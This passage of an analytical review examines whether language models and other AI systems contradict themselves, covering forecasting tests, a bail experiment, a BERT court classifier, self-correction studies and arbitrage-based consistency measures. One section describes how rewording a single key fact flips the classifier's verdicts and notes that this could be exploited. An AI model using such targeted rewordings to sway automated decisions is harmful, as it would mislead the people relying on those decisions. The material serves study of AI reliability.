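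Failures found by guided search matter more when an opponent can choose the inputs. Chess players almost never reach a board with no pawns and four pieces each, and an opponent could not easily steer the game towards one of the positions the search found. In other settings, an opponent can seek out and exploit rare weaknesses. Fluri and colleagues point out that researchers have beaten strong Go programs with simple strategies designed against them. The failure rate on random inputs therefore understates how often a system will fail when adversaries probe it.

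### Forecasts that cannot all be right

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues wrote or collected 380 questions about events that mostly lay years ahead, and put them to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in the versions of March 2023. They asked each question three times and took the median. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2:

| Rule | Tests | A violation is strong if | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
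|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | the two probabilities miss 100% by over 20 points | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 104 | any two of four forecasts differ by over 20 points | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | five forecasts are badly out of order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | the two products differ by over 4 points | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4's 58.8% on Bayes' rule is less dramatic than it looks because the threshold for that rule is much stricter. The score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a score of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of only 0.04. In the earlier example of a government that may fall and an election that may come early, the consistent fourth answer was 75%. An answer of 64%, which is 11 points off, would count as a strong violation, but two forecasts whose sum missed 100% by 11 points would not count as one under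 the negation rule.

The monotonicity score, by contrast, can understate a contradiction. It depends only on the order of the five forecasts, and swapping two neighbours gives a score of 0.05. A model could predict a slower 100-metre record for 2032 than for 2028, which is impossible, and the error would not count as a strong violation if the other forecasts were in order. The share of GPT-4's forecasts with some contradiction of this kind may therefore be higher than 16%.

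Comparisons between the two models on the same rule are safer. GPT-4 had less than half as many strong violations as GPT-3.5-turbo on three of the rules. On Bayes' rule, it had 30 out of 51 against GPT-3.5-turbo's 35, a difference that could easily be chance. Fluri and colleagues suggested that complicated rules might keep exposing errors as models improve, but there is some evidence against this. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models revise their probabilities more closely in line with Bayes' rule, with a correlation of 0.91 between its measure of coherence and the logarithm of model size. All the models it covers still revised their probabilities too little.

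Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation failures were reading errors, which GPT-4 did not make. GPT-3.5-turbo overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then gave the probability of the opposite event.

The earlier estimate that randomness causes less than 20% of strong rewording violations comes from tests of GPT-3.5-turbo, which produced a strong violation in 6% of tests when the wording stayed the same and in about 30% when it changed. The researchers report no same-wording control for GPT-4. If GPT-4 varied as much between attempts, randomness could account for about half of its 12.5% strong violation rate.

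### Bail and human rights

The bail experiment used US criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers created five versions with a better record and five with a worse one, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether the person should get bail. Under their rule, a worse record must never lead to a more favourable decision. They asked about bail rather than the risk of reoffending because an extra crime might, in odd cases, make reoffending less likely, but it should never help someone get bail. The rule therefore rests on a principle of fairness rather than logic, though few people would dispute it.

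GPT-3.5-turbo broke the rule for 78 suspects, or 5%. According to the paper's appendix, most of the 78 involved an answer of "undecided", which the model was not supposed to give. Only three went from a clear no to a clear yes, and seven from a clear yes to a clear no. The main text makes the 78 sound more alarming than they were by describing them as cases in which the model denied bail and then changed its decision when the record got worse. Each suspect also had ten altered versions, so ten chances to produce a violation. The count fell to 21 when the researchers allowed the model more randomness in its wording, so the 5% is not stable.

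Low rates are unsurprising here, because each suspect was described by only a few numbers and a model can be consistent by following a crude rule. A rule such as "refuse anyone with more than three convictions" would make its decisions consistent but not necessarily just.

The other legal test produced much more serious failures. Fluri and colleagues used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to train a classifier on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier read the facts of a case and predicted whether the court had found a human rights violation, with 82% accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo then reworded a single fact, and the researchers checked that the meaning had not changed. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction changed only in cases where the classifier had put the probability of a violation close to 50%. When they picked the fact to which the classifier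 gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation", while only 7% changed in the other direction.

Such a lopsided result suggests that the classifier's predictions did not just change at random. It already predicted violations about 15% more often than the court found them, and unfamiliar language may have increased that bias. One published rewording replaces the court's standard phrase "the first applicant" with "the primary petitioner", which means the same thing but is unlike the court's usual wording.

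Here, unlike in chess, the failures found by a targeted search are also the ones most likely to matter in practice. The researchers needed access to the classifier's internals to find the most important fact, but a lawyer could often guess it. Lawyers also choose their words carefully, so if a change of wording can reverse a decision, someone will learn which words to use.

### Newer models

Similar tests on later models show that the problem persists, at least for models released up to late 2025. None of the later tests described here covers legal decisions.

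*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the forecasting test. It tested GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, with web search on 1,587 questions from the middle of 2026 and on related questions written by another model. GPT-5.1 is a better test of the idea than GPT-4 was, because forecasting systems built on language models now compete with expert human forecasters. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but they missed by about 22 percentage points (root-mean-square error). For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the error was 47 points. This measure gives extra weight to the largest errors, so the typical error was probably smaller. GPT-5.1 did much better on forecasts that had to rise in order, breaking that rule by an average of less than 2 points per step.

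Faulty questions are unlikely to explain much of the contradictions, because the researchers inspected 50 sets of questions for each rule by hand and found no mistakes. Randomness explains more, since averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 reduced the combined error on opposites and sets of outcomes by 42% and the ordering error by 53%. A good deal of contradiction remained after averaging.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied similar rules to chess evaluations by six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models evaluated pawnless positions, written in standard chess notation, and the same positions rotated by 180°. The most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs. Many of the failures were misreadings. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected a legal position, mistakenly claiming that White had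 two kings. The models were much more consistent under left-right reflection, where GPT-5.1's evaluations stayed within three pawns for 73% of pairs. Five of the six models answered without extended reasoning, and the results are not evidence about engines built for chess, such as Leela.

Some recent results are good. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most of the models it tested on two simple rules. One rule implies, for example, that bitcoin cannot be more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. These results may differ from the worse ones because of how the questions were asked. The two prices are possible outcomes of a single forecasting question, so a model may well have seen them together.

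Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this difference. They looked for sets of forecasts that would guarantee a loss to anyone who bet according to them. For example, if a model gives two rival outcomes chances of 60% and 50%, a person relying on those forecasts would pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B each answered questions for 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules of probability. When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule failed in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were asked in the same chat, Gemini failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. The sample is small, and the test apparently counts even tiny contradictions, but the drop suggests that these models can follow the rules of probability and break them mainly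 when their other answers are not in the chat. A tester who wants to find contradictions should therefore ask the questions separately, because in a shared chat a model can make its second answer fit the first even if the first is wrong.

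## Would the model have found the same errors by itself?

A model would sometimes find the same errors by itself. Language models rarely change an answer once they have reached it. When asked to review their work, they correct some of their mistakes, and they correct most of them on puzzles that state every condition in the question. But a model reviewing one answer can't detect that it contradicts an answer from a different conversation, so a consistency check may find errors that a review misses. A capable model could also run the check on itself. No one yet knows how many of the errors found by consistency checks a good self-review would miss.

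A model may notice an error on its own while answering, only when asked to review its answer, or only when shown a second answer that contradicts the first. A model can have one of these abilities without having the others.

### While it is still answering

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often go back over a result they have already reached. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes anything. They collected 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models, the largest of which was a version of DeepSeek-R1. Another language model marked each point where the working reached a possible answer, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. The researchers counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

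Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer they started from, and for most models less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. That 2% understates the models' ability to correct themselves, because many reflections followed an answer that was already right. The change in accuracy is more informative. The text after the first answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, although it made up 17% to 48% of what the models wrote. If a model's first answer is wrong on 30% of problems, a 3-point gain means it corrected about one error in ten, on balance. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

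This method doesn't count mistakes that a model catches before it reaches a first answer. However, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a similar result for checks made after answering. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

A model can also recover from an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted errors in a model's working. On school maths problems, models from the R1 family still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while leaving the error uncorrected in the working. They corrected it openly in less than 6%. Reading a model's working is therefore an unreliable way to tell which errors it detected.

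### Planted errors and natural ones

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat their own errors differently from other people's. Tsui placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. In his simplest example, the statement was that 1 + 1 = 3. The model corrected the claim when the user made it, but ended its reply without correcting it when the claim appeared as the model's own answer.

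He measures the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected when the error is the model's) / (share corrected when it is the user's).

When an error was their own rather than a user's, 14 open models without extended reasoning reached the right answer much less often. The average relative drop, called the blind spot, was 64.5%. For example, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error came from the user, but only 28% when it was its own, would have a blind spot of 65%. Missing knowledge can't explain this, since the models could correct the same errors when they came from a user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%.

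Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning correctly answered 92% of altered school maths problems when the error was its own and 89% when it was the user's. Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data, because ordinary chat models are trained on examples with almost no corrections. When he trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many with corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to today's leading reasoning models.

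It is also a poor guide to natural errors. Tsui deliberately chose planted errors, many of which a model could easily fix. When he presented models' own errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. He treats this as a minimum for the share of its own errors that a model knows enough to catch. The true share could be higher, for example if some models deferred to the user. But this small number tells us more than the large one about what a model would miss, because a consistency check has to find natural errors.

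### When someone asks for a review

Early results were discouraging. Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when asked to correct themselves without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and argued that researchers had often overstated self-correction by using unrealistic set-ups or unfair comparisons. Some reported improvements depended on access to the right answers.

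More recent results depend heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, who also recount this history, had five models answer questions and then review and revise their answers without outside help. Their tasks included logic puzzles (find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions), BBEH (hard reasoning problems) and HLE (expert-level exam questions, here multiple-choice). The published results imply these rates:

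| Model | Logic puzzles: wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | BBEH, open-ended: repaired | Spoiled | HLE: repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 15% | 24% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 14% | 24% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 22% | 7% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | under 1% | 24% | 25% | 19% | 52% |
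| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 9% | under 1% | 16% | 27% |

(Gemini Pro was version 3 on the first two tasks and 2.5 on HLE. It got only 3% of the logic puzzles wrong, so its 100% covers just a few answers.)

On the logic puzzles, a model can test its answer against conditions stated in the question, which is close to running a consistency check on itself and works well. Expert exam questions have no such conditions to test against. On HLE, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their scores still rose because they started with far more wrong answers than right ones. This looks more like guessing again than noticing mistakes, since a new guess on a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right.

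Stav and colleagues did not compare review with answering the question again, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. They also did not test the strongest models of 2026. Gemini Pro's result on BBEH may be the best indication of what to expect from strong models. Gemini Pro got 81% of the open-ended problems right at the first attempt and then repaired only 9% of its errors.

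We can't infer how often a model notices its errors from how often it repairs them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which covers some older models, GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors but corrected only 27%. A Claude model detected 10% and corrected 29%, so it must have fixed some errors without flagging them. Detection is the fairer comparison with a consistency check, because a violation doesn't supply the right answer either. But a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a model that rejected all its answers would detect every error.

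### When both answers are in front of it

The evidence is thinnest for the case where a model sees two contradictory answers. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that has one model write two sentences for the same place in a text, then prompts a model to judge whether they contradict each other. According to a later review, *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), the judgments reached an F1 score of about 80% (a measure that penalises both missed contradictions and false alarms). This suggests that even the models of 2023 could usually recognise a contradiction when they were shown both sentences.

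Recognising a contradiction is easier than deciding which answer is wrong, and how the tester asks can influence that decision. In *Who Flips?* (2026), the tester shows a model an argument for a different answer. In one version, the tester also tells the model that it wrote the argument in an earlier session. The tester then asks what the correct answer is, given this new reasoning. A model that changes its answer may have recognised a mistake or may just be going along with the latest argument.

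Models also don't always tell the user about a conflict they can recognise. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) provides suggestive evidence, though it covers conflicting instructions rather than conflicting answers. Models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether two assigned personas were compatible, but in 22% when carrying out a task under both personas. In another 36% of the task responses, they mentioned some tension without calling the instructions incompatible.

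### What a single conversation leaves out

In the earlier example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup in one conversation and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage in another. If someone asks it to review the 40%, it can go through the injuries, the opponents and the recent results, and 40% may still look reasonable. Seeing the contradiction requires both answers, and the 50% isn't in that conversation.

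The earlier experiment by Filbry and colleagues supports this explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules of probability far less often when it answered the related questions in the same chat.

A model reviewing its own answer also relies on the same knowledge that produced the answer, so if it has learned something false, it may repeat the mistake in the review. *Relational Response Fields* (2026) cites studies in which the errors models made when checking their work were correlated with the errors they made when producing it. A rule about which of two probabilities must be larger can be applied without relying on the model's knowledge of the subject.

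However, a capable model could write the related questions itself, answer each in a fresh session and compare the results. Models already wrote the rewordings in most of the experiments described so far. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a tool called CHIME that rewords questions about software bug reports, checks whether ChatGPT's answers agree and uses the result to correct those answers. A model that asked the same questions under the same conditions as a human tester would find the same violations, because the check doesn't require any knowledge that the model lacks.

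I think the reply is right about what a model could do, but some of the advantage of an outside check survives it.

If a model detects no error in its 40% answer, nothing in particular prompts it to generate a question about the final. A tester who applies a standard list of rules to every answer can ask that question without first suspecting an error. The questions also have to be asked in separate sessions, whoever asks them.

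An outside check also requires less trust in the model. If a model reports that it found no contradictions in its own forecasts, the user has to believe the report. With an outside check, the user can read the answers and redo the comparison. This matters most for answers that people can't verify in any other way, and it would still matter if models became excellent at finding their own mistakes.

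The computation used for an outside check could instead go towards the original question. Asking ten related questions takes about as much computation as reviewing the original answer ten times, or making one much longer attempt at the question. Some of the errors that a check exposes would probably disappear if the model used that computation to think for longer, just as Leela's large contradictions became rarer with more search.

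### Consistency against a model's stated confidence

A model can also signal an error by reporting low confidence. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared reported confidence with three measures of consistency. It tested 16 language models, including several Llama and Mistral models, on six sets of questions covering facts, reasoning and programming.

The measures were:

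- **Stated confidence:** the model gives a confidence score together with its answer.
- **Resampling:** the tester repeats the identical question and measures how often the answers agree.
- **Rewording:** the tester paraphrases the question and measures agreement again.
- **Added context:** the tester puts an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question and measures how much the answers shift. For example, a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle comes before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

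The added-context measure, which Wu and colleagues call C3, is itself a consistency check. It requires the answer to stay the same when an irrelevant sentence is added.

They scored each measure by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over the 16 models:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Resampling | Rewording | Added context |
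|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.542 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU (high school statistics) | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (facts in longer texts) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.528 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

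Stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, it also differed from actual accuracy by an average of 78 percentage points, because the models usually gave high confidence and were usually wrong. All three consistency measures did much better, except on the statistics questions, where no measure worked well.

This is strong evidence that a model's answers can contain signs of an error that its stated confidence doesn't reveal, but weaker evidence about how well a model can review its own answers. A confidence score given along with an answer is a single quick judgment, while the consistency measures drew on dozens of answers to each question. A model that wrote a critique first, or reviewed its answer 30 times, might have done better. The researchers also excluded most models that reason at length from this comparison because of the cost.

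Rewording the question did slightly worse than asking the identical question again (resampling) on all six sets. This counts against the idea that logically related questions will find errors that repetition can't. Wu and colleagues blame paraphrases that changed the meaning, which fits the earlier evidence on faulty rewordings. Added context beat resampling by 0.015 to 0.079, but it compared two sets of answers, 30 with the original question and 30 with the extra sentences. If the resampling score used only the first set, added context had twice as many answers to use.

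### A rule-based detector against resampling

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaQA, a detector that comes closer to a fair test on computation used. The model first answers a question, then writes several restatements and several negations of its answer and judges separately whether each is true. It should accept the restatements and reject the negations. MetaQA flags the original answer if the average score for breaking these rules is at least 0.5.

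Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT, which repeats the original question and looks for disagreement. They tested four models, all now old, on 1,582 factual questions. With GPT-4o, MetaQA flagged 50% of the wrong answers, compared with 31% for SelfCheckGPT, averaged over three datasets. Of the answers MetaQA flagged, 70% were wrong, compared with 63% for SelfCheckGPT. MetaQA used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a plain answer, and SelfCheckGPT used about 18 times as many.

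An example from the MetaQA paper shows how a rule can catch an error that resampling misses. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, a model answered 10%, a common myth. It gave much the same answer each time it was asked, so SelfCheckGPT's score was only 0.2. But when the model was asked to judge restatements of the claim, it rejected all of them, and MetaQA's score was 0.75.

MetaQA asks the model whether its own claim is true, which is largely a form of self-review, so it is hard to credit this result to rules rather than self-review. The model in the example rejected every restatement of the 10% claim, and it might well have rejected the original if asked about it in a fresh session. The comparison needs that simpler test as a baseline, but Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA only with SelfCheckGPT.

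The resampling baseline may also have been weaker than it should have been. The paper gives a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 0.1 for all models in all experiments, but also reports that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5. If the baseline ran at 0.1, its answers would have been nearly identical, leaving little disagreement to detect.

### Models that approve their own work

If a model usually approves its own writing, the writing might be good or the model might be a lenient reviewer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gives a reason to worry about leniency. Among ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, those whose generation and evaluation agreed more were also more likely to repeat known medical mistakes.

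The researchers measured agreement with 12 tests. In each one, a model produces something that should have a certain property, and the same model then has to confirm that property in a new prompt. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to answer it. In another test, Gemini 2.5 chose the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example and listed its attributes, then denied that it had all of them. The researchers adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance-level agreement and 1 meant perfect agreement.

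To measure mistakes, the study used a collection of realistic clinical cases in which doctors had confirmed that a model's answer was wrong. It recorded which of these mistakes each of the ten models repeated and grouped them by medical concept, such as triage, which gave 440 combinations of model and concept. It also controlled for each model's score on ordinary medical exam questions, which averaged 90%.

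The estimated odds of repeating a known mistake were about 12% higher for a model whose agreement score was 0.1 higher. This association was only narrowly statistically significant after accounting for the correlation between results from the same model (p = 0.036). Within a given model, however, higher agreement on a concept did not predict more mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66).

A correlation across models between consistency and mistakes can help someone choose among those models, and it is a reason not to choose the one that agrees with itself most. It can't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes. The 440 combinations come from only ten models, which differ in age, developer, training and many other ways. The correlation was also substantially weaker without one of the 12 tests, which covered correct answers with incomplete reasoning.

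One possible explanation is that some models say yes too readily. Such a model would confirm its own outputs and get a high agreement score whether or not it understood the concept. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from real consistency. If the tendency explains much of the result, the models with the highest agreement would also be poor reviewers of their own work. The medical data can't confirm this, because they record the models' mistakes but not whether the models would have caught them on review.

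### The comparison that would settle it

What we need to know is how many errors a consistency check finds that self-review doesn't. A researcher could take questions with known answers, collect a model's wrong answers and apply both methods to them. With invented numbers for 200 wrong answers, the result might look like this:

| | Self-review flags the error | Self-review misses it |
|---|---|---|
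| **Consistency check flags it** | 50 | 30 |
| **Consistency check misses it** | 40 | 80 |

Here the check finds 80 errors and self-review finds 90, but the check finds 30 that self-review misses, so using both methods would catch 120. If the totals stayed at 80 and 90 but 75 errors appeared on both lists, the check would add only five. We can't distinguish these cases using separate scores for the two methods, such as those in the studies by Yang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues.

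The researcher would need a second table for right answers, because either method could find every error by flagging every answer. Both methods should use the same amount of computation. If the consistency check uses ten related questions, self-review should get ten attempts in fresh sessions, or one attempt of the same total length. A third method that only repeats the original question would show whether the consistency rules add anything to resampling.

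A consistency violation shows that a set of answers contains an error, while in self-review the model usually judges a single answer. To compare the two methods fairly, a researcher could have the model review each answer in a set separately, then count how many of the faulty sets each method flags.

We know of no published study that makes this comparison. Yang and colleagues matched the cost of their two methods fairly closely, but neither method was a plain self-review. Wu and colleagues applied four measures to the same questions, but only the quick confidence score used the model's own opinion. A first version of the experiment would need little new work, because Yang and colleagues already have the questions, the answer key and MetaQA's verdicts. They would mainly need to ask each model, in fresh sessions and with the same budget, whether its original answer was right.

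## Are more consistent models more accurate?

In forecasting, more consistent models are usually more accurate. Two studies compared language models on events whose outcomes were already known, and in both, the models that contradicted themselves less tended to forecast better. General ability probably explains much of this, and the relation disappears for some consistency rules. Making a particular set of forecasts consistent improves them only a little.

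If more consistent models tend to be more accurate, someone choosing between two models for long-term forecasts could pick the one that contradicts itself less, without waiting years to see which forecasts were right.

### Turning contradictions into profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) makes the main comparison between consistency and accuracy. Fluri and colleagues had scored each rule in its own way. The newer study puts all rules on one scale by measuring how much money a trader could make from the contradiction.

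Each forecast serves as a price, as in the betting test by Filbry and colleagues. Giving an event a 60% chance counts as offering to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens.

If prices never changed, the trader could repeat this forever and make unlimited profit from any contradiction. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume prices move as the trader trades. A trader who moves the price of an event from x to y earns ln y − ln x dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − y) − ln(1 − x) dollars if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. They measure the size of a contradiction by the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

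Take a forecaster that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The second forecast implies that the event itself has a 40% chance. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are consistent, and earns

- ln(p/0.5) + ln(p/0.4) if the event happens, and
- ln((1 − p)/0.5) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) if it doesn't.

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. That happens at p ≈ 0.45, where both are about 0.010. For any forecast a of a statement and b of its negation, the same steps give

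profit = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but the profit is about 0.057, more than five times as much. Paleka and colleagues want this difference. In the first case, the forecaster's two answers put the chance of the event at 50% and 40%. In the second, they put the chance that it doesn't happen at 11% and 1%, so an insurer covering that outcome would charge 11 times as much on one answer as on the other.

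The study counts a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit when a model forecasts 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite. Those forecasts add up to 10 points more than 100%, but near the extremes a much smaller gap is enough to fail. Forecasts of 1% and 96% also fail, though they add up to only 3 points less than 100%.

The measure is also directly connected to accuracy. Forecasters are often scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and the trader's profit is the difference between two such scores. A violation of 0.010 therefore means the consistent pair of forecasts would have scored 0.010 better in total, whatever the outcome. This guaranteed loss is usually small. A forecaster that gives every question a 50% probability loses 0.69 per question compared with a perfect one, while OpenAI's o1-mini lost an average of 0.07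 per *pair* of questions on the negation rule. If consistency predicts accuracy well, it must be mostly because contradictions accompany other errors.

### Ten rules and two sets of questions

The study used ten rules, in three groups:

- **Two related questions.** These are the negation and rewording rules and the rule from the World Cup example, that if A implies B, then B must be at least as likely as A.
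- **Combinations of two events.** The chance of A and B together cannot exceed the chance of either one, or fall below their sum minus 100%. The chance that at least one happens has similar limits. A third rule requires the chances of A and B to have the same total as the chances of "A and B" and "A or B". A fourth requires the chance of "A or B" to equal the chance of A plus the chance of "B but not A".
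- **Conditional probabilities.** The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, must equal the chance of both. A longer version adds a third event. The last rule requires the chance of A to equal the average of its chances with and without B, weighted by how likely B is.

The researchers used two sets of base questions. The first had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The second had 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. The model swapped some of the people or places in these questions, because questions drawn straight from an article would mostly have the answer "yes". All the events were settled between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. A model with internet access looked up the answers to the news questions, and its error rate was below 5% in the researchers' tests.

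GPT-4o then wrote the negations, combinations and conditional versions. A model rated up to 2,000 possible combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each rule to avoid absurd pairs, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected sets that didn't fit the rule, for example because the "negation" was not the exact opposite of the original question.

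The study tested eight models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview), with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Most forecasters answered 500 sets of questions for each rule, with each question asked separately.

### The correlations

Accuracy here means the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A positive correlation in this table means forecasters with larger violations had worse Brier scores. The last two columns show how often o1-mini failed.

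| Rule | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini fails, market | o1-mini fails, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| Both events | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| At least one event | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| Totals of "and" and "or" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
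| A, or B but not A | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
| Conditional, three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| Weighted average | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
| All rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | | |

Paleka and colleagues also used a second measure, which compares each mismatch with the random variation expected from a forecaster that simulates the world many times and counts outcomes. This measure gave higher overall correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

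The o1-mini columns show that one of the best reasoning models of 2024 still contradicted itself often, failing more than half of the negation checks on both sets of questions.

According to the paper's summary, its consistency measures correlate positively with accuracy, but this isn't true of every rule. On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on negation had slightly better Brier scores. That may be chance, but the differences between rules also follow a pattern. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten rules. It fails the two conditional rules with products (0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5) and the rule about "B but not A", and these three have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. Passing the other seven may be poor evidence of accuracy because some forecasters do it by staying near 50%. The pattern is weaker on the market questions, where the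 "B but not A" rule has a correlation of only 0.20.

### How much the correlation can bear

Eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, make at most 16 forecasters, and two versions of the same model are hardly independent. Even with 16 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.49 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.8. The correlation of 0.92 for the conditional probability rule is stronger evidence, but it is the highest of 20 figures in the table and so is probably too high. The rule also did well on the news questions, but the same forecasters answered both sets, so the two results are not independent.

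General ability is the obvious common cause of consistency and accuracy, since a stronger model reads questions more carefully, which helps it both to avoid contradictions and to forecast. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, the exam benchmark, and got 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news questions. The correlations with consistency were only slightly stronger by the arbitrage measure (0.62 and 0.49), and clearly stronger by the second measure. These figures don't establish how much a buyer who already knows the exam scores would learn from consistency.

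The researchers excluded forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, such as the basic version of the smallest Llama. They did this to avoid inflating the correlation between consistency and accuracy, since a very bad forecaster is probably also very inconsistent. But the cutoff would also exclude a consistent forecaster that scored this badly, and including one would weaken the correlation. Someone using consistency checks because they don't have the outcomes couldn't apply this cutoff, since calculating a Brier score requires them.

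There is also some evidence that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions, it became more consistent on the rules they targeted but not reliably more accurate.

### Newer models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison, with 15 models that include versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit.) Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. The ranges overlap, so the 14 answers can contradict one another. Models that contradicted themselves more tended to have higher (worse) Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

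The measure keeps prices fixed and limits the total amount the trader can bet. A profit of 0.2 means that at least one forecast has to move by 20 percentage points before the set can be consistent. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

That narrow range makes the 0.91 less impressive. Nobody can predict much about the next day's return from the last 60, so a forecaster does well here by stating sensible frequencies and sticking to them. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster that only stated the bell-curve frequencies would score about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. In such a test, accuracy is close to consistency. On a question about an election or a war, accuracy also depends on knowledge of the world, which a consistent model may lack.

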